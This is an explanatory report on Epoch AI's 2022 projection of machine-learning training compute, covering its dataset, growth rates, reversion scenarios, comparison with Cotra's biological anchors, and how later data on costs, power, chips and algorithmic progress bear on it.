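# Epoch's "Projecting Compute Trends in Machine Learning" (2022) and how its forecast of training compute has fared

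## The question the report asked and the data it used

Tamay Besiroglu, Lennart Heim and Jaime Sevilla published *Projecting Compute Trends in Machine Learning* in 2022 on the website of Epoch AI, a research group that forecasts developments in AI. The report uses 70 years of data to project training compute as far as 2080. Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a machine learning model. It is measured in FLOP, or floating-point operations, such as additions and multiplications. FLOP/s is a different unit, which measures how many of these operations a chip performs per second.

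The counts are very large, so forecasters express them in orders of magnitude (OOMs), or factors of ten, and describe their growth by its doubling time. A quantity that doubles every 6 months grows fourfold (0.60 OOM) a year and about a million-fold in a decade. One that doubles every 20 months grows about 1.5-fold (0.18 OOM) a year and 64-fold in a decade. Most of the rest of this report is about which of these two rates applies, and for how long.

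Forecasters want to know future compute partly because they can measure it in a standard unit, which data and algorithms lack. Epoch AI's *Grokking bioanchors*, a May 2022 guide to an earlier forecast, also gives reasons to think that compute matters a great deal. Many of the methods behind deep learning (the training of neural networks with many layers) were decades old, and they became competitive only when researchers had enough compute to run them. Scaling experiments have since shown that models improve fairly regularly as compute grows. By the guide's figures, training compute had risen by a factor of 10 billion since 2010, while better algorithms had brought a 44-fold gain in efficiency since 2012. This doesn't prove that compute will stay the main bottleneck, which the guide lists as an open question. If it does, forecasting AI requires both a forecast of compute and an estimate of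 how much compute a given level of ability needs.

Besiroglu, Heim and Sevilla called their results "projections, not predictions" because they were naively extending past trends rather than giving their best guess about future training runs. One reason they gave for the distinction was that Moore's law, the long-running observation that the density of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years, might break down within a few decades. Compute would then grow more slowly than even the slow trend in their data.

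### The milestone dataset

The data came from *Compute Trends Across Three Eras of Machine Learning* (Sevilla, Heim and colleagues, February 2022), a paper on which all three had worked. It describes 123 "milestone" systems that the team collected, dating from 1952 onwards. Each system had to have a learning component, experimental results and some advance on the state of the art, along with at least one mark of notability, such as more than 1,000 citations, historical importance or deployment in a notable setting. Papers from 2020 onwards had not had time to gather citations, so the team used its own judgement for those.

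Few papers state their training compute, so the team estimated it in one of two ways. Where a paper described the model and its training in enough detail, they counted the operations directly. Otherwise they estimated compute from how long the chips ran, how fast they were, and what share of that speed the training used. The second method is rougher. In Epoch AI's *Compute trends across three eras of machine learning* (2022), a web summary of the paper, the team says that it often assumed this share was 10% and often guessed the chip from the year of publication. Comparing the two methods on a few papers suggested that most estimates were right to within a factor of about two, which is tolerable in a series spanning some 19 orders of magnitude. Both methods cover only the final training run, because researchers rarely report the trial runs before it.

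Selection bias is probably a bigger problem than measurement error. The dataset leans towards systems that appear in academic papers and has few closed commercial models. If a laboratory trains a very large model and publishes nothing about it, the dataset will not include it.

Sevilla and colleagues removed a few unusually small models, then fitted straight lines to the logarithm of compute over time. They obtained the ranges below by refitting the lines to 1,000 random resamples of the data.

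| Series | Models | Doubling time (months) | 95% range (months) | Growth per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All models, 1952–2010 | 19 | 21.3 | 17.0–29.3 | 1.5-fold |
| All models, 2010–2022 | 98 | 5.6 | 5.0–6.2 | 4.4-fold |
| Regular-scale models, 2010–2022 | 72 | 5.7 | 4.3–9.0 | 4.3-fold |
| Large-scale models, September 2015–2022 | 16 | 9.9 | 7.7–17.1 | 2.3-fold |

Before 2010, training compute grew slowly, doubling every 20 months by the paper's rounded estimate, which is close to Moore's law. Researchers were mostly just using better chips as they became available. The change of pace around 2010 is the paper's firmest finding. Moving the break to 2012, the more usual date for the start of deep learning, changes the later doubling time by about a tenth of a month.

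### Which trend describes the largest run

The last row of the table covers a group of corporate models that used far more training compute than the rest, starting in late 2015 with DeepMind's Go-playing program AlphaGo. The paper's abstract puts their compute requirements at 10 to 100 times the older trend, but its conclusion puts them at 100 to 1,000 times. The group's compute grew more slowly than that of the other models, doubling about every 10 months.

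The authors chose the group's models by eye, then found a statistical cutoff that reproduced their choice. The cutoff was compute at least 0.76 standard deviations above the average, on a logarithmic scale, for models of about the same date. Lower cutoffs, which included more models, gave doubling times of 10.7 and 11.6 months, so the slower pace does not depend on the exact cutoff. But it is based on between 16 and 32 models, and the authors acknowledged that it might be noise. They also suggested possible causes: the chip shortage of 2020–22, the difficulty of spreading one training run over many processors, limits on budgets, and undisclosed large models. The cause matters for a forecast because a chip shortage is temporary, whereas a budget limit would directly affect how long any fast trend can last.

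A projection of the largest run, meaning the training run with the most compute up to a given date, depends heavily on which of these rates it uses. Over ten years, doubling every 6 months multiplies compute by about a million, while doubling every 10 months multiplies it by about 4,000, so two forecasts with the same starting point end up a factor of 256 apart.

*AI and Compute* (2018), by Dario Amodei and Danny Hernandez of OpenAI, estimated from 15 systems that training compute was doubling every 3.4 months. Lyzhov (2021), in *"AI and Compute" trend isn't predictive of what is happening*, then showed that the compute used in the largest training run had doubled about ten times between 2015 and 2018 but less than once between 2018 and 2021. Staying on OpenAI's trend would have required a model with roughly 100 times the compute of GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, and Lyzhov estimated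 that such a model would cost between $0.2 billion and $1.5 billion. Sevilla and colleagues thought that both results came from fitting one trend line to two populations of systems. A few exceptional projects in 2016 and 2017 steepened the first estimate and made the following years look like a standstill.

Fitting only the record-setting runs would avoid the problem, since the largest run is by definition a record. The paper does this in an appendix but warns against relying on the result, because a few outliers dominate such a short list. The outliers are AlphaGo Master and AlphaGo Zero, two successors of AlphaGo from 2017. Excluding them, the training compute of record-setting runs since 2016 doubles every 7.5 months. The appendix is inconsistent about the doubling time when they are included, giving 8.5 months in its table and a year in its text.

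Besiroglu, Heim and Sevilla used the 6-month doubling time for a table of the largest runs and did not discuss the 10-month one, although the strictest reading of their own data would have supported slower growth. One argument for the faster rate is that the trends for regular and large models could not both continue indefinitely. By 2022 the fitted line for large models was about 1.6 orders of magnitude (OOM) above the line for regular models, but the regular line was rising faster by a little over a quarter of an OOM a year. If extended, the lines would meet in about six years, after which "large-scale" models would be smaller than ordinary ones. Later data favoured the faster rate. Sevilla and Roldán (2024), in *Training compute of frontier AI models grows by 4-5x per year*, found that compute grew 4-5x per year from 2010 to May 2024, doubling every five to six months, with similar growth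 among frontier models (those with the most compute at the time of their release).

### Cotra's anchors and her three forecasts

A figure like 10 to the power of 30 operations means little by itself, so *Projecting Compute Trends in Machine Learning* compares its projection with estimates from Ajeya Cotra's *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors* (2020), a long draft report written at the grantmaker Open Philanthropy. TAI stands for transformative AI. Cotra asked when a developer could afford to train a single model whose many copies would change the world at least as much as the Industrial Revolution did. She treated the human brain as proof that general intelligence is possible, and asked how much computation had gone into "training" it. That question has several defensible answers, so she used six, called the biological anchors, and gave each a weight.

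| Anchor | What sets the requirement | Median FLOP | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | The computation of one brain from birth to age 32 | 10^28 | 5% |
| Neural network, short horizon | A brain-sized network that learns from quick feedback | 10^32 | 15% |
| Genome | A model with brain-like processing power and as many parameters as the genome has bytes | 10^33 | 10% |
| Neural network, medium horizon | The same network with slower feedback | 3 × 10^34 | 30% |
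| Neural network, long horizon | The same network with very slow feedback | 10^37 | 20% |
| Evolution | The computation of all nervous systems since the first neurons | 10^41 | 10% |

The remaining 10% covers the possibility that every anchor is much too low. Google's 2022 language model PaLM took about 2.5 × 10^24 FLOP to train, more than three orders of magnitude below even the lifetime anchor.

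The neural network anchors carry most of the weight, and Cotra derived them from a formula:

training FLOP = *F* × *H* × *K* × *P*^*α*

*F* is the computation the model performs per "subjective second", the time it needs to process as much data as a person does in a second. Cotra's central value was about 10^16 FLOP, ten times her estimate for the brain. *P* is the number of parameters, the adjustable values in the network, at about 3 × 10^14. *K* and *α* come from evidence on how much more data a model needs as its number of parameters grows. *H*, the horizon length, is roughly how much experience it takes to tell whether a change to the model made it better or worse. It may be one subjective second for predicting the next word, and years for a skill whose results appear slowly. Cotra called *H* her biggest source of uncertainty. Since it multiplies everything else, it largely explains why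 the three network anchors are so far apart.

Her model combined compute requirements with affordability. Epoch AI summarises the three separate forecasts she made for affordability. The price of computation would halve about every 2.5 years, levelling off after a fall of six orders of magnitude. Spending on a training run would double every 2 years after 2025, up to a ceiling of 1% of the largest economy's GDP. Algorithmic progress, meaning training methods that reach the same performance with less compute, would halve the requirement every two to three years, up to a limit that varied with the anchor. Together, her price and spending assumptions make the affordable FLOP double about every 13 months after 2025, which is between the slow and fast trends in the milestone data.

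The 2022 report kept Cotra's anchors but replaced her compute forecast with a single extrapolation of total training compute. Prices and spending are not variables in it and affect it only through the reversion date, the uncertain date at which the authors assumed growth would become closer to the Moore's-law trend than to the fast trend since 2010. The report leaves out algorithmic progress, so its projected dates for passing the anchors are later than they would be if better algorithms were included. Cotra stated her anchors for the algorithms of 2020, and at her own rate of improvement, ignoring the limits she set, twenty years of progress would lower each anchor by two to three orders of magnitude.

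Forecasting total training compute as a single series has several advantages over forecasting its components separately. Each extra component needs its own growth rate and ceiling, and adds another chance of error. In *Forecasting transformative AI: the biological anchors method in a nutshell*, on the blog Cold Takes, Holden Karnofsky called Cotra's forecast the most informative he knew of but counted its many assumptions against it. The total is also easier to observe than its parts. Outsiders can estimate a model's FLOP from its design, but its cost is harder to estimate. Epoch AI's *Trends in the dollar training cost of machine learning systems* points out that a company that builds its own chips may pay far less per hour than its cloud customers do, because it has already paid to develop them. And a forecast of the total can still be right when forecasts of the parts are wrong, for example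 if chips improve more slowly than expected and firms compensate by spending more.

A single trend line for training compute combines growth in spending with improvements in hardware, so it cannot show which will stop growing first. According to summaries of Epoch's later work in *All articles*, its index of publications, the dollar cost of final training runs grew by about 0.5 OOM a year between 2009 and 2022, while the computing speed that a dollar buys doubled about every 2.5 years, or 0.12 OOM a year. Together these make 0.62 OOM a year, almost exactly the growth in compute in the milestone data, so increased spending accounts for about four-fifths of the fast trend. Cotra's model limits spending to 1% of GDP. Extrapolating the logarithm of FLOP sets no such limit, so Besiroglu, Heim and Sevilla had to find one elsewhere.

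## How long fast growth could be paid for

Most of the fast growth in training compute has come from higher spending. If that growth continues, the cost of the largest run will rise tenfold every two to three years, while a rich country's economy takes decades to double. Eventually nobody will be able to pay for such a run, and compute can then grow only as fast as chips get cheaper and budgets expand with the economy, which is roughly the Moore's-law trend. Hardly anyone disputes this argument, but people disagree about when growth will slow. That depends on what a run costs now, the most anyone would pay for one, and how quickly computing gets cheaper.

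### From OpenAI's trend to the whole US economy

In 2018, Amodei and Hernandez already expected cost to eventually limit growth in compute. In OpenAI's *AlexNet to AlphaGo Zero*, better known as *AI and Compute*, they estimated that compute was growing tenfold a year, mainly because researchers kept finding ways to use more chips at once and were willing to pay for them. The largest runs used hardware that cost a few million dollars to buy, while the world spent $1 trillion a year on hardware, so they thought absolute limits were far away. But tenfold annual growth would close that gap of five or six orders of magnitude in only five or six years, plus whatever time falling prices added.

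A few weeks later Carey (2018), in *Interpreting AI compute trends*, estimated when this growth would become unaffordable. He started from $10 million, a rough cost for AlphaGo Zero that included the experiments before the final run. He assumed that computing would become ten times cheaper every 4 years (the long-run trend) to 12 years (the recent one). He based his spending ceiling on the US government's largest technical projects. The Manhattan Project took nearly 1% of a year's GDP, and NASA took about 0.5% at the height of the Apollo programme. He therefore allowed 1% of US GDP, or $200 billion, for a single AI experiment. He allowed $20 billion for a private company, about what Amazon or Google then spent on research and development in a year.

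On these numbers, a government could keep up with the trend for 5 to 6 years and a company for 3.5 to 4.5. Specialised chips that made computing a further 1,000 times cheaper would add 3 to 4 years. Carey's overall range was 3.5 to 10 years. He called these figures upper bounds because the trend could end earlier if AI turned out to be less useful than investors hoped.

Lohn and Musser (2022) extended the same trend in *AI and Compute*, a Georgetown University report that reuses OpenAI's title, and priced it at Google's cloud rates. The largest run would cost as much as the search for the Higgs boson ($13.25 billion) by May 2023 and more than US GDP by June 2026. If the compute that a dollar buys doubled every four years, the second date moved only to November 2026, and if it doubled every two years, to May 2027. Lohn and Musser also estimated that about 35 million AI chips reached data centres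 each year, and found that the trend would exhaust the supply by the end of 2025.

Lyzhov had already shown that actual runs were falling behind this trend. The projected dates therefore show when the extrapolation becomes absurd rather than when real budgets run out. Compute that doubles every 6 months would reach the same limits much later.

### The three scenarios

Besiroglu, Heim and Sevilla repeated Carey's analysis with their own 6-month doubling time to choose a range of reversion dates. They arrived at three scenarios, counted from 2022.

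| Scenario | Years for computing to become ten times cheaper | Years added by specialised chips | Years of fast growth | Reconstructed figure | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bearish | 12 | 0 | about 8 | 8.3 | 75% |
| Middle of the road | 7 | 3 | about 12 | 12.4 | 20% |
| Bullish | 4 | 6 | about 18 | 18.2 | 5% |

The weights are the authors' best guesses, and readers can try others in a notebook the authors published. The weighted mean is about 9 years, which puts the reversion date around 2031. The authors gave each scenario a probability distribution and combined the three using these weights, so their model produces a range of reversion dates, with most of the probability near 2030.

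The reconstructed figures come from a formula in which compute grows 0.60 OOM a year:

years = *H* / (0.60 − *c*) + *s*

*H* is the spending headroom in OOM, the gap between what a run costs now and the most anyone would pay. The yearly fall in the cost of computing, also in OOM, is *c*, and *s* is the number of years that specialised chips add. This reconstruction uses Carey's method and the published scenarios, and the value of *H* is inferred. A headroom of 4.3 OOM, or a factor of 20,000, reproduces all three durations. Spending could rise from $10 million to $200 billion, for example, but any other start and ceiling with the same ratio would fit equally well. In the bearish scenario *c* is 1/12, or 0.083, and 4.3 divided by 0.52 is 8.3 years.

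With Carey's own inputs, including compute growth of 1.03 OOM a year, the formula gives 4.5 to 5.5 years for a government, while he gets 4.9 to 6.0. The results differ because his footnotes mistakenly subtract the fall in costs from 0.97, the number of years compute takes to grow tenfold, instead of from 1.03, the number of OOM it grows in a year. The mistake makes little difference here because both numbers are close to one. With a 6-month doubling time, it would have cut the bearish scenario to less than three years, so Besiroglu, Heim and Sevilla evidently did not repeat it.

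The spending ceiling has a fairly small effect because only its logarithm enters the formula. Replacing $200 billion with Carey's $20 billion for private firms shortens the bearish scenario by about two years, to 6.4 years. The growth rate matters far more. If compute doubled every 10 months, as it did among the large-scale models in the milestone data, the same headroom would last about 15 years.

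### What has happened to prices and costs

According to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* dashboard, updated on 5 November 2026, the price-performance of AI chips (how much computing a dollar buys) has risen by 49% a year since 2023. That is 0.17 OOM a year, or tenfold in 5.8 years, about twice as fast as in the scenario to which "Projecting Compute Trends in Machine Learning" gave a 75% probability. Price-performance was nearly flat until mid-2024 and then roughly doubled as buyers moved to Nvidia's Blackwell chips, so a three-year average may not be a good guide to the long run. The 49% figure also covers chips already specialised for AI, so adding the scenarios' extra years for specialised hardware would risk counting the same gains twice.

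Cheaper computing alone would have stretched the 8.3 years to about 10. But compute has also grown faster than the 2022 report assumed. Epoch AI estimates that training compute for frontier language models has grown fivefold a year since 2020, while training costs have risen 3.5-fold a year, or 0.54 OOM. At that pace, costs would take about 8 years to rise by 4.3 OOM. The two changes roughly cancel, so the bearish duration still looks reasonable even though both rates behind it were too low.

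Costs grow more slowly in an older series. In *The Rising Costs of Training Frontier AI Models*, Cottier, Rahman and colleagues (2024) estimated the amortised cost of each run, which is the value the hardware loses during training plus the cost of electricity. This amortised cost grew 2.4-fold a year from 2016, with a 90% range of 2.0 to 2.9. The most expensive model they covered was OpenAI's GPT-4 (2023), at $40 million. Starting from GPT-4, costs would reach $200 billion around the start of 2030 if they rose 3.5-fold a year, or in late 2032 if they rose 2.4-fold. The mean reversion date of 2031 lies between the two.

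Spending would reach the ceiling much sooner if the ceiling applies to the purchase price of the hardware. Cottier and colleagues estimated that price at $800 million for GPT-4, twenty times the amortised cost, and found that such prices grew 2.5-fold a year. At that rate, they would reach $200 billion in early 2029. Carey's $10 million was an estimate of the cost of using the hardware, so amortised cost is closer to his method. But somebody has to buy the chips before a run can start, and a lender or cloud company will look at the purchase price.

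The ceiling now looks less firm than it did in 2018. The Carnegie Endowment for International Peace estimates that the largest US technology companies will spend some $670 billion on building compute clusters in 2026. That is about 2% of US GDP, twice the share that Carey thought a government might devote to one experiment. But the money pays for many data centres with many uses, and only a small part of it goes to any single training run. According to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer*, OpenAI has committed about $50 billion to compute in 2026, a quarter of Carey's ceiling, and most of its research compute in 2024 went to experiments rather than final training runs. If its compute spending keeps tripling each year, the rate listed in Epoch AI's *AI scaling*, it will pass $200 billion in 2028.

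### Power, chips, data and time

Carey's method treats money as the only limit. Later forecasters asked whether the power stations, chips and data would exist. Epoch AI's *Can AI scaling continue through 2030?* (2024) covers four physical constraints. For each, the researchers projected the supply in 2030 and worked out the largest training run it would allow, assuming that a run lasts two to nine months and that one company can obtain 10% to 40% of the available power and chips.

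| Constraint | Supply in 2030 | Largest run (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|
| Power at one site | 1–5 gigawatts | 10^28 to 3 × 10^29 |
| Power across several sites | 2–45 gigawatts | 2 × 10^28 to 2 × 10^30 |
| Chips | Equivalent of 20–400 million Nvidia H100s | 10^29 to 5 × 10^30 |
| Data | 400 trillion to 20 quadrillion tokens (word fragments or their equivalent) | 6 × 10^28 to 2 × 10^32 |
| Latency | Set by delays within each training step | 3 × 10^30 to 10^32 |

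Latency limits training because each step has to finish before the next can begin, and processing more data per step helps only up to a point. The researchers concluded that a run of about 2 × 10^29 FLOP would probably be feasible by 2030, enough for compute to keep growing fourfold a year. They expected power to become a constraint first, followed by chips. They did not assess whether anyone would spend the hundreds of billions of dollars required, so the study complements Carey's.

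Their power estimate starts from Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, which was trained in 2024 on a cluster with a capacity of about 27 megawatts. A run of 2 × 10^29 FLOP would use 5,000 times as much compute. More efficient chips would cut the power needed by a factor of 4, less precise arithmetic by 2, and spreading the work over a longer run by 3. That leaves an increase of about 200-fold, to 6 gigawatts. Reaching that in six years would require power per run to grow about 2.4-fold a year. According to Epoch AI's *AI energy use*, the record for power capacity in a single data centre has doubled every 10 months since mid-2024, or 2.3-fold a year, so construction is roughly on pace. In a 2025 update, *AI in 2030*, Epoch AI again judged that growth could continue to 2030, and named a change in investor sentiment, tight regulation and shortages of chips or energy among the most likely reasons for a slowdown.

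The threefold saving from longer runs may be the hardest to obtain. Epoch AI found that training time for frontier language models had grown 1.4-fold a year since 2020, and that longer runs had supplied about a third of all scaling since 2018. But a developer who waits can start with better chips and algorithms, so beyond some length a run is worse than a shorter one that starts later and finishes on the same day. If chips and algorithms together improve at a continuous rate *g*, what a run of length *L* achieves by a given day is proportional to *L* × *e*^(−*gL*), which is greatest when *L* = 1/*g*. If algorithms improve threefold a year and hardware 1.35-fold, *g* is the natural logarithm of 4.05, or about 1.4 a year, and the best length is 8.6 months. Epoch AI expected runs to reach that length around May 2027, with a 90% range from 2025 to 2029. If runs then stopped getting longer, fivefold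 annual growth in compute would fall to about 3.6-fold unless developers added chips faster.

Adding chips faster is difficult because training compute has been outgrowing chip production. The computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has risen about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, half the rate for training compute. The leading labs can outgrow the supply for a while by taking a larger share of it. Josh You, in Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026), estimates that the five best-resourced developers together used less than half of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025. If two labs with a combined 20% share grew a third faster than the total, they would have 40% after two and a half years and about 80% after five.

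Once that room is gone, the laboratories' compute can grow only as fast as chip production. Chip production currently grows 2.5-fold, or 0.40 OOM, a year, which is slower than the fast trend but more than twice the Moore's-law rate. A forecast with a single reversion date does not distinguish this intermediate stage. Restoring fourfold growth would require annual investment in AI infrastructure to more than double every year, from perhaps $1 trillion in 2027, which You thinks would be feasible only if AI dramatically accelerated economic growth.

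Construction time also slows growth. Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times* estimates that each tenfold increase in scale adds about a year between planning a project and using it. A company can rent a few thousand chips almost at once, but a large data centre takes one to three years and a new chip factory four to five. Investors who want to see returns before committing more money therefore have to wait longer at every stage. By this estimate, a trillion-dollar cluster would arrive in about 2035 instead of about 2030. The delay applies to a laboratory's total compute, and the authors thought that training runs could keep growing fivefold a year for another one or two years if laboratories gave them a larger share of it.

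A forum post, *Slowdown After 2028*, similarly projects that training compute will grow three to four times more slowly after 2027–2029. A slowdown of that size would reduce the recent growth rate of 0.70 OOM a year to about 0.2, close to the Moore's-law trend.

### Forecasts that start from investment

Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) forecasts compute from its components, as Cotra did. It calculates the size of each year's largest run from the money invested in hardware, the hardware's price-performance and the length of the run. In the median scenario, investment grows about threefold a year until a single cluster costs $200 billion in 2030, and compute grows 4.6-fold a year. After that, shortages of power and chips limit investment growth to 20% a year. With price-performance rising 1.35-fold a year, compute would then grow about 0.21 OOM a year.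 Modelling spending and supply limits explicitly thus gives nearly the same slowdown as the 2022 report, at nearly the same date as in its bearish scenario. The forecast is still very uncertain, with the largest cluster in 2030 costing $30 billion in the conservative scenario and $1 trillion in the aggressive one.

All of these forecasts estimate what developers could afford or build. In *A Theory of Training Profit-Optimal LLMs*, Hao and Merrill (2026) asked how much a company should spend to maximise profit. In their model, a monopolist chooses the size of a language model and the amount of training data. A better model attracts more customers but costs more to train, and a larger one costs more to run. Optimal spending depends heavily on how quickly improvements in quality lose their value to customers. Under their default assumption, optimal spending on training can grow at most 4.11-fold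 a year. If each improvement is worth as much as the last, the limit is 7.59-fold.

Hao and Merrill compared these limits with the fivefold growth in training compute and concluded that, by default, developers were scaling up too fast. But the limits apply to spending in dollars, and the fivefold figure is growth in FLOP. The limits should be compared with the dashboard's 3.5-fold growth in training costs, which is below even the default limit. The spending may still be unprofitable, because the model gives only upper bounds and leaves out competition.

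Their warning about hardware is sounder. If price-performance stopped improving, spending would have to grow as fast as compute. The limits on profitable growth would then fall to between 3-fold and 4.66-fold a year, so fivefold growth in compute would exceed them under every version of demand they considered. The same would be true if developers ran short of training data, because cheaper computing would then lower the optimal budget. However, money may not be the tightest constraint for the next few years. In *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026), a case study of Anthropic's data-centre plans, Epoch AI concluded that financing was unlikely to be the immediate obstacle to further growth.

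## The simulation and the slowdown it projects

Besiroglu, Heim and Sevilla simulated 10,000 possible paths for training compute and took the median at each date. For each path, they drew a fast growth rate, a slow growth rate and a reversion date at random, so the spread of the paths reflects their uncertainty about all three.

### Building one path

The authors start by resampling the systems published since 2010 at random with replacement, so some systems appear several times and others not at all. They then refit the trend line, whose slope is the path's fast rate, *f*. They repeat the procedure on the systems from before 2010 to get a slow rate, *a*.

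Besiroglu, Heim and Sevilla considered Moore's law too well established for the wide range that Sevilla and colleagues had obtained from the few early systems. They therefore averaged *a* with *b*, the growth rate that corresponds to doubling every 20 months:

*m* = √(*a* × *b*)

Epoch acknowledged that this makes the Moore's-law rate, *m*, artificially precise. The central estimate barely changes, from 21.3 months to 20.6, but the range shrinks from 17–29 months to about 18–24. Over 40 years, the original range would leave compute uncertain by about 3.6 orders of magnitude, and the narrower one by about 1.9. Some of the confidence in the long-range results therefore comes from a prior belief about Moore's law.

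Next, the authors draw a reversion date, *R*, from their weighted mixture of scenarios. Growth does not switch from one rate to the other on that date. In any year *t*, the growth rate *g* is a weighted geometric mean of the two:

*g* = *f*^*w* × *m*^(1 − *w*)

The weight on the fast rate, *w*, falls from 1 towards 0 as time passes:

*w* = *e*^(−*x*²/2), where *x* = (*t* − 2022) / (*R* − 2022)

Here *x* measures how far the path has come towards its reversion date. It is 0 in 2022 and 1 at *R*.

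The last step grows compute from its 2022 level at the rate *g*. "Projecting Compute Trends in Machine Learning" writes this as the 2022 level multiplied by *e*^(*gt*), with *t* now counted from 2022. Taken literally, that expression would also apply each year's lower rate to earlier years, and a path with a reversion date of 2030 would gain only 0.6 OOM during the 2030s. The published medians gain 3.75 OOM in that decade, so the example below applies each rate only to its own year.

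For example, a path with *R* = 2030 might have doubling times of 6 and 20 months, which correspond to growth rates of 0.60 and 0.18 OOM a year. In 2025, *x* is 3/8 and *w* is 0.93, so growth is 0.60^0.93 × 0.18^0.07, or about 0.55 OOM a year. The last column starts the path from the published median for 2025.

| Year | Weight on the fast rate | Growth (OOM a year) | Doubling time (months) | Largest run (FLOP) |
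|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 1.00 | 0.60 | 6.0 | 10^24.1 |
| 2025 | 0.93 | 0.55 | 6.5 | 10^25.9 |
| 2030 | 0.61 | 0.375 | 9.6 | 10^28.2 |
| 2035 | 0.27 | 0.25 | 14.5 | 10^29.8 |
| 2040 | 0.08 | 0.20 | 18.2 | 10^30.9 |
| 2050 | 0.002 | 0.18 | 20 | 10^32.7 |

The slowdown begins immediately and takes about two decades. Growth is 8% below its starting rate in 2025 and 38% below at the reversion date. Ten years after that date, it is still slightly above the Moore's-law rate. Growth would slow much more abruptly if a budget suddenly ran out.

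At the reversion date (*x* = 1), the formula gives a weight of *e*^(−1/2), or 0.61, but the authors state that the weight is 1/2, consistent with their definition of that date. The weight falls to 1/2 only at *x* = 1.18, about 18% further from 2022, which means 2031 for a reversion date of 2030 and 2043 for one of 2040. Replacing *e*^(−*x*²/2) with 2^(−*x*²) would fix this. Growth in 2030 would then be 0.33 OOM a year on the example path, and compute in 2050 would be about half an OOM lower.

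### The projected medians

The table gives the median for the largest run at each date and the paper's count of how many of Cotra's six anchors it exceeds. The doubling times in the last column follow from the medians.

| Year | Median (FLOP) | 95% interval | Anchors exceeded | Doubling time since previous row (months) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 | 10^25.90 | 10^25.33 to 10^26.14 | 0 | |
| 2030 | 10^28.67 | 10^26.71 to 10^29.47 | 0 | 6.5 |
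| 2040 | 10^32.42 | 10^29.27 to 10^34.71 | 1 | 9.6 |
| 2050 | 10^35.26 | 10^31.78 to 10^38.86 | 3 | 12.7 |
| 2060 | 10^38.10 | 10^34.35 to 10^42.49 | 5 | 12.7 |
| 2070 | 10^40.79 | 10^36.83 to 10^45.49 | 5 | 13.4 |
| 2080 | 10^43.32 | 10^39.04 to 10^48.18 | 6 | 14.3 |

The 2030 interval extends 2.0 OOM below the median but only 0.8 above it, because an early reversion date can remove a lot of growth, while even a very late one cannot raise growth above the fast trend. The interval also includes the slower pace of the large-scale models. Doubling every 10 months from the example's starting point would give about 10^27.0 FLOP in 2030, near the bottom of the range. By 2050 the interval is nearly symmetrical and spans seven OOM.

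If compute instead kept growing fourfold a year from the 2025 median, it would reach 10^28.9 FLOP in 2030, 10^34.9 in 2040 and 10^41.0 in 2050. The slowdown therefore lowers the projection by about 0.2 OOM in 2030 (less than a factor of two), 2.5 in 2040 and 5.7 in 2050 (a factor of about 500,000).

The medians slow down much less than the published formulas imply. Their doubling time lengthens to about 13 months in the 2040s and 14 in the 2070s, and never gets near 20. Under the formulas, a reversion date of 2030 leaves practically no weight on the fast rate by 2070, and even a date of 2040, the centre of the bullish scenario, would have compute doubling every 19 months by then. The reversion date would have to be around 2055 for the formula to match the medians' pace in the 2070s. Taking the median of many paths does not explain the gap, because nearly all of them should be close to the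 slow rate by the 2070s.

The example path starts from the published 2025 median but falls below the published medians by 0.4 OOM in 2030, 1.6 in 2040 and 2.6 in 2050. Besiroglu, Heim and Sevilla do not explain the difference. The notebook they published may calculate the weight or the reversion dates differently from the written description. Until someone checks it, the medians for 2040 and later are less reliable than the one for 2030.

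### When the projection passes the anchors

"Projecting Compute Trends in Machine Learning" forecasts that the largest training run will pass the lowest of Cotra's anchors around August 2030, with a 95% interval from January 2029 to May 2038. It forecasts that the largest run will pass the median anchor, which it puts at 10^34.36 FLOP, around August 2046 (June 2039 to July 2060), and the highest around May 2072 (January 2057 to June 2089). The paper concludes that within about 25 years large training runs will exceed half of the compute budgets Cotra had suggested might be enough for a transformative model.

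The middle date is sensitive to the unexplained gap. The example path, with a reversion date of 2030, would not pass 10^34.36 FLOP until about 2059. The formulas reproduce August 2046 only if the reversion date is about 2036, later than the central dates of the two scenarios that together carry 95% of the weight.

"Projecting Compute Trends in Machine Learning" also seems to use somewhat higher values for several anchors than the rounded medians in Epoch AI's guide to Cotra's report. The guide puts the lifetime anchor at 10^28 FLOP, which the median projection would pass in late 2028, almost two years before the date the paper gives. With the guide's values, the projection would exceed two anchors in 2040 and four in 2050, rather than the paper's one and three.

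The intervals around these dates cover uncertainty about growth in compute but treat each anchor as a known number, even though the anchors are at least as uncertain as the growth. Cotra's central estimates for the neural network anchors range from about 10^31 to 10^38 FLOP, depending on the horizon length. If training compute followed the projected medians, it would take more than two decades to grow by those seven orders of magnitude.

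### What better algorithms would change

All of these dates leave out algorithmic progress, and that omission affects them more than almost anything else in the model.

Besiroglu and Sevilla later helped estimate the missing quantity. *Algorithmic progress in language models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024) used more than 200 evaluations of models from 2012 to 2023 to measure how quickly the compute needed for a fixed level of performance fell. The required compute halved about every 8 months, with a 95% interval of 5 to 14 months. That is an efficiency gain of nearly threefold a year, or a little under 0.5 OOM.

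As an illustration, if efficiency tripled every year from 2022, the requirement would fall by a factor of 59,000 in ten years. The projected largest run would then pass the median anchor around 2032 instead of 2046, the lowest anchor in 2026, and the highest around 2040. The projected compute is unchanged in this calculation, but the requirement falls almost as fast as compute rises.

Other plausible rates give very different dates. In *Measuring the Dark Energy of AI Progress* (2026), Hans Gundlach studied a public contest to train a small language model to a fixed standard as quickly as possible. He found gains of about 1.6-fold a year, which would put the median anchor around 2037. In Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* (2026), Anson Ho guesses that the true rate is about tenfold a year once all stages of training are included, which would put the anchor in 2028. His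 80% range runs from twofold to 50-fold, and the top rate would have put the anchor in 2026. *The Closing Window* (2026), a paper on how governments might restrain advanced AI, cites estimates from threefold to 60-fold.

The illustration also assumes no limit to the savings. Cotra thought better algorithms could lower the requirement for her medium-horizon anchor by at most about three orders of magnitude. Threefold annual progress would reach that limit by 2028, which would put the median anchor around 2037.

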